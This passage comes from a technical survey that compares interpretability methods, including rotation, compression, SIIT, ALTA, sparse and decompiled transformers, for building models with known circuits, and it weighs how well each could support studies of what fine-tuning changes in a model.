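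These biases leave much less support for claims about how common or how small the changes are. The finding that a single weight can hide an old skill depends on how Tracr arranges its weights, and so do the learning rates at which its programs break. The max-identifier kept its ranking at the lowest learning rate despite its brittle weights, but its separate variables may have helped, and there is no comparable result from a learned model. This result suggests that fine-tuning can keep one stage of a program and change the next, but not that it usually does.

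## Can a compiled model be made more realistic and keep its known circuit?

A fairer test of fine-tuning would use a model whose weights resemble those of a learned model but whose circuit the researcher still knows. Training a compiled model makes its weights more realistic, but it can also move them away from the program. Some researchers have tried to make compiled models more realistic, and others have tried to recover programs from learned models. Jain and colleagues took a small step in the first direction by adding noise to their compiled weights.

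### Rotating the residual stream

The simplest change is to rotate the residual stream, which Lindner and colleagues suggest as a way to hide the compiler's axes. Let $R$ be a rotation matrix, so that $RR^{\top} = I$. The model's answers stay the same if one replaces the stream $x$ with $xR$, multiplies every matrix that reads from the stream by $R^{\top}$, and multiplies every matrix that writes to it by $R$. For the first matrix of an MLP layer, for example,

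$$(xR)(R^{\top}W_1) = xW_1,$$

so the hidden neurons receive the same inputs as before.

Rotating the residual stream does not create superposition, because rotation preserves angles. Variables that had perpendicular directions remain perpendicular, and the stream has as many dimensions as before. Attention stays just as saturated, and if an idle head's matrices were all zeros, they remain so.

Rotation wouldn't change how fine-tuning proceeds under SGD with momentum, which Jain and colleagues used. The gradient for $R^{\top}W_1$ is the original gradient multiplied by $R^{\top}$, so each update is a rotated copy of the original update. In exact arithmetic, the rotated and original models would give the same answers after any number of steps. Under Adam they could diverge, because Adam scales the step for each weight separately.

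A researcher could therefore rotate a counter that has already learned the shortcut and repeat the pruning without any new training. If removing a single weight no longer restored the count of "a"s, the single-weight result would have depended on the compiler's choice of axes.

### Compressing the residual stream

To create overlap between variables, Lindner and colleagues compress the stream. They train one matrix $W$ that maps the original $D$ dimensions to a smaller number $d$. Every layer writes to the smaller stream through $W$ and reads from it through $W^{\top}$, and all the compiled weights stay frozen. Training minimizes

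$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\mathrm{loss}\big(f(x), \hat f_W(x)\big) + \sum_i \big\|h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $f(x)$ is the compiled model's output, $h_i(x)$ is the output of its layer $i$, and the hats mark the same quantities in the compressed model. The first term rewards right answers. The second rewards reaching them through the same intermediate values.

For the program that computes the fraction of "x"s, compression reduced the residual stream from 14 dimensions to 6 with no real loss of accuracy. Lindner and colleagues examined where $W$ mapped each variable in an 8-dimensional version. The position numbers had overlapping directions, which does little harm because a token has only one position. The variable that marks "x" tokens shared part of its space with the input dimension for the letter "x", which carries nearly the same information. This is superposition in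 a model whose original features are all known, which is hard to obtain any other way.

The same matrix discarded the dimensions for "a", "b" and "c", since the program only needs to distinguish "x" from other letters. If the model were then fine-tuned to compute the fraction of "b"s, it would first have to relearn how to tell "b" from "a". The old program would look hard to reuse because compression had removed that information, regardless of whether fine-tuning generally reuses existing programs. Adding a loss term that rewards keeping all the letters distinct would probably prevent this.

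Compression can also change the program. On a program that sorts distinct numbers, the compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the compiled model's was only about 0.8. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable for each number's target position. The compiled model stores it as a one-hot vector, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number.

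This happened even though every compiled layer was frozen and the loss penalized differences at each layer. The frozen layer still produces a one-hot vector, but $W$ determines where each entry goes and can place them all at different points along one line. Such a change increases the loss, but the penalty doesn't rule it out. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the compiler's labels are no longer an exact ground truth for a compressed model.

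A change of encoding matters for a fine-tuning study because a wrapper can be simpler on a numerical count than on a one-hot count. A researcher who relied on the labels from before compression would misjudge how small a wrapper could be, and might attribute to fine-tuning a change that compression had made. The compressed model therefore needs its own check against the program before fine-tuning starts.

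Compression also leaves several other biases in place. Gupta and colleagues point out that compression doesn't change the model's structure, so components that contain only zeros remain. The frozen attention weights also keep their factor of 100.

### Training a new model to carry the circuit

Gupta and colleagues use *strict interchange intervention training* (SIIT) to train a new transformer from scratch, with the compiled model as a guide to how its parts should behave. They first pair each MLP layer in the compiled model with the MLP layer at the same depth in the new one, and each attention head with a randomly chosen head at the same depth. The new models have up to four heads per layer, while compiled models usually have one or two, so some of the new heads are outside the circuit.

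Training then combines three losses. Suppose the program counts "a"s, the base string has four of them, and the source string has seven.

- The interchange loss compares the two models after the same swap. If the component that writes the count takes its value from the source string, the compiled model answers 7, and the new model should too.
- The strictness loss applies to components outside the circuit. Swapping one of these in the new model should leave the answer at 4.
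- The behaviour loss applies without any swap, when the answer should be 4.

An earlier version of the method lacked the strictness loss. Models trained that way gave the right answers and passed the tests on the paired components, but components outside the intended circuit also affected the output. The intended circuit is therefore incomplete, and a researcher could mistake a mechanism that existed before fine-tuning for one that fine-tuning built.

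The collection, InterpBench, contains 86 models, 85 with circuits compiled with Tracr and one with a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit that picks out the right name from earlier in a sentence. Most took between one and eight hours to train on a single graphics processor. One of the smaller models counts the "a"s in its input, a task that closely matches that of Jain and colleagues' compiled counter. It got every test string right, and swaps outside its circuit left the answer unchanged 99.94% of the time. Another replaces each element with the number of smaller elements, much like the ranking step of the max-identifier.

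### How far to trust the trained circuits

Tests that change one component at a time give strong evidence for these circuits. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until every swap in the validation data had the intended result. In further tests, swapping a component outside the circuit changed the answer 0% of the time, to the nearest percent, on 12 of the 16 tasks and at most 9% of the time on the others. Replacing a component's output with its average gave similar results.

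Replacing everything outside the circuit with averages at the same time gave worse results. On the 14 tasks where the model chooses among fixed answers, accuracy ranged from 63% to 100%. On the two tasks with numerical answers, it was 52.5% and 0%. The 0% was on the task of computing the fraction of "x"s, where an answer counts as correct if it is within 0.05 of the original. Allowing errors of up to 0.25 raised accuracy to 84%, but that is a generous margin for a number between 0 and 1.

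Gupta and colleagues say that replacing so many components together can push a model's internal values outside their normal range, and that ordinary models have the same problem. Another possibility is that components outside the circuit back each other up, so that changing one has no effect but changing all of them does. To discourage this in the 69 models they added later, Gupta and colleagues swapped a random selection of the outside components at each step, half of them on average.

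The circuits are also known only at the level of whole heads and MLP layers. SIIT specifies which component writes the count, but training determines which directions encode it. SIIT also doesn't specify whether an attention head does its job through where it attends or what it copies. After fine-tuning, a researcher could swap the component's whole output, but couldn't read the old count from known dimensions as they could in a compiled model. Gupta and colleagues suggest applying SIIT to smaller subspaces in future work.

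The strictness loss covers only inputs like those in training, so a head that is inactive on random strings might be active on unusual ones. For example, strings with a planted correlation between "a"s and "b"s would need a separate check. Each model also does only one task, so these models address unnatural weights much better than superposition.

Even so, SIIT combines natural weights with a circuit chosen in advance better than any other method so far. It also lets researchers repeat an experiment on many models that implement the same program. Sun and Toneva used a technique from the same paper to make the 100 variants of each program in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. Fine-tuning many versions of one counter would show how much of an outcome is due to chance, which can't be determined from the single figures in Jain and colleagues' tables.

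### Extending the collection

Making more of these models is harder than the size of InterpBench suggests. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied SIIT to 30 more programs from TracrBench, a 2024 collection of 121 RASP programs that had already supplied 59 of the programs in InterpBench. One program didn't compile within the time limit, and 21 of the trained transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left eight usable models.

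Tan and colleagues also found that many of InterpBench's 86 models have duplicate circuits. They excluded 48 models whose circuits had the same connections between components as those of eight others, and one more because its released version was defective. Many of the programs apply a single function to each element, such as doubling or tripling it, which probably explains most of the duplicates.

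Duplicates are a nuisance when training a graph neural network to recognize circuits in models it hasn't seen, but they could be useful for fine-tuning. A model that doubles numbers could learn to triple them without changing which components it uses, so any change in the circuit would be one that the task didn't require. TracrBench could supply more pairs like this.

The recognition network might help identify the circuits of fine-tuned models, which are no longer known. Tan and colleagues scored the network on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every connection in the circuit ranks above every connection outside it. Its median score on 16 unseen cases was 0.946, and 0.926 when they removed its ability to pass information between connections. They limit their conclusions to models with circuits known by construction, and a fine-tuned model might differ from these in ways that make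 the network less accurate.

### Compiling some parts and training others

Shaw and colleagues train the MLP layers and compile the rest of the model, so the attention heads do exactly what the program specifies. In their language, ALTA, a researcher can run a program on the training inputs and record the value of every variable before and after each layer. They then train the MLP layers to turn each recorded input into the corresponding output.

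They tested this on three programs for parity. The training strings had up to 20 symbols and the test strings had 21 to 40. All three programs were perfect when fully compiled, but the partly trained versions differed:

| Program | Method | Partly trained version on longer strings |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential, absolute positions | updates the result one symbol at a time, finding the previous symbol by its position number | failed |
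| Sequential, relative positions | does the same, but looks one place to the left | succeeded at every length tested |
| Sum and modulo | counts the 1s, then looks up whether the count is odd | succeeded only for numbers of 1s that occurred in training |

So a model can match its program at every step on the training data but differ from it on other inputs. Models trained in the ordinary way, on answers alone, behaved like the sum-and-modulo version.

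Shaw and colleagues predicted these failures without training anything. They write an MLP layer as a set of rules, each with one or more conditions. A set is *minimal* for a dataset if removing any rule or condition would change some result on that data. Their loss combines errors in the recorded steps with a small penalty on the size of the weights. They prove that if the set is minimal, any small change to a single compiled MLP weight increases the loss. If the set isn't minimal, at least one weight has no effect on the errors, and the penalty alone pushes it towards zero.

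The proof covers a model learning its own program, not a new task, but the second half suggests a problem for fine-tuning studies. Random 46-letter strings over a nine-letter alphabet almost never contain more than 20 "a"s. The parts of a compiled counter that handle higher counts would go unused during fine-tuning on such strings, and any penalty on weight size would gradually erase them. If a researcher then tested the counter on a string with 30 "a"s, it would seem to have lost its old ability, although the new task did not cause the loss.

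ALTA makes compiled models only partly realistic. Its attention weights use the same default factor of 100 as Tracr's, so attention still saturates. Its learned MLP layers are more natural, but the researcher knows what they do only for inputs that the recorded steps cover.

### Starting from a learned model

The reverse route is to train a model first and then look for its program. Friedman and colleagues' Transformer Programs (2023) make the program easy to find by restricting the model. During training, the model may only use discrete variables and must learn attention that ends up all-or-nothing, so that software can convert the result into readable code. The model learns its program from data, but the restrictions make it almost as artificial as a compiled one. A model fine-tuned under the same restrictions would still convert into code, so a researcher could compare the programs from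 before and after fine-tuning line by line.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restrict only the number of connections. They trained language models on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining error.

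One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or double quotation mark. An early MLP layer produces one signal that detects an opening quotation mark and another that distinguishes single from double marks. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested, much as the compiled program computes the fraction of "x"s. It marks opening brackets, and an attention head averages the marks over the text so far. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Researchers have successfully predicted a new failure from only a few circuits in learned models.

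The circuits are still inferences. Gao and colleagues showed that a model can still do a task when they replace everything outside the task's circuit with averages, and fails when they replace the circuit itself, but they acknowledge that this test is incomplete. Explaining each of the three circuits they studied in detail took a researcher about a day. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

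These models have an advantage over a compiled counter for fine-tuning experiments because they do many things at once. The quotation circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network, so training on an unrelated task could disturb it through the other 32. Gao and colleagues have released the weights and the circuits, which such an experiment could use. Experimenters would have to decide whether fine-tuning may change the zero weights, because changing them would give the model the same spare capacity as a compiled one.

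Gao and colleagues also tried to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one by training the sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate between the two models' internal values at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. A second example worked less well. If the method improves, a researcher could use it to track a known variable while an ordinary model is fine-tuned, although the bridges might stop translating accurately as that model changed.

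### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) put no restrictions on training. They first rewrite a small trained transformer as a program in a dialect of RASP. The program is exactly equivalent to the model if a fixed linear operation can replace each normalization layer. It is also very long, because every path by which information can reach a layer becomes a separate variable. One model with four layers of four heads each became a program of 16,201,616 lines.

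They then delete lines that have no causal effect on the output and replace learned matrices with simple operations, such as selecting the position that holds the same letter. They count a decompilation as successful if the shorter program matches the model's predictions at every relevant position on at least 90% of inputs. For a model that finds the most frequent letter in a string, these steps cut the program from 16 million lines to three.

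Successful decompilation depended on whether the model had learned a general method. Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. They could decompile a model for all eight algorithmic tasks where at least one still worked on the longer inputs, but for none of the three where every model failed. For simple formal languages, they succeeded on nine of the 14 where the model handled longer inputs and on none of the other three.

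The recovered programs sometimes differ from those a person would compile. Tracr's sorting program ranks each number by counting how many others are smaller. The sorting model that Huang and colleagues decompiled writes out its answer one number at a time, and at each step attends most strongly to the smallest number larger than the one it just wrote. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this method is convenient for a model that produces its output in sequence. Still, if a compiled model keeps its ranking during fine-tuning, we learn little from that about learned models that don't rank the numbers.

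A researcher could decompile a model, fine-tune it, and decompile it again. This would use the most natural weights of any method here, but the circuit would again be inferred rather than known, since the recovered program may disagree with the model on up to 10% of inputs. With planted shortcuts, fine-tuning might also leave the model with many interacting special cases. The second decompilation would then probably fail, and that failure alone wouldn't show whether the model still contained the old program.

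### The methods compared

Fine-tuning on a second task is not a main experiment in any of the papers that introduced these methods, so the last column of the table gives the main difficulty such a study would face.

| Method | Weights | Knowledge of the circuit | Main difficulty for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | compiled, with hidden axes | exact | saturation and separate variables remain |
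| Compression | compiled layers with a learned, overlapping stream | approximate, since encodings can change | may discard information the new task needs |
| SIIT | learned, close to ordinary ones | chosen in advance and tested, for whole components | directions within components are unknown |
| ALTA with recorded steps | compiled attention, learned MLP layers | exact for attention, limited to the recorded inputs for MLP layers | attention is still saturated |
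| Transformer Programs | learned under discrete restrictions | readable from the converted code | the restrictions must continue during fine-tuning |
| Weight-sparse transformers | learned, almost all zero | inferred, with strong causal tests | fine-tuning may fill in the zeros |
| Decompilation to RASP | ordinary | inferred, with at least 90% agreement | may fail on the fine-tuned model |
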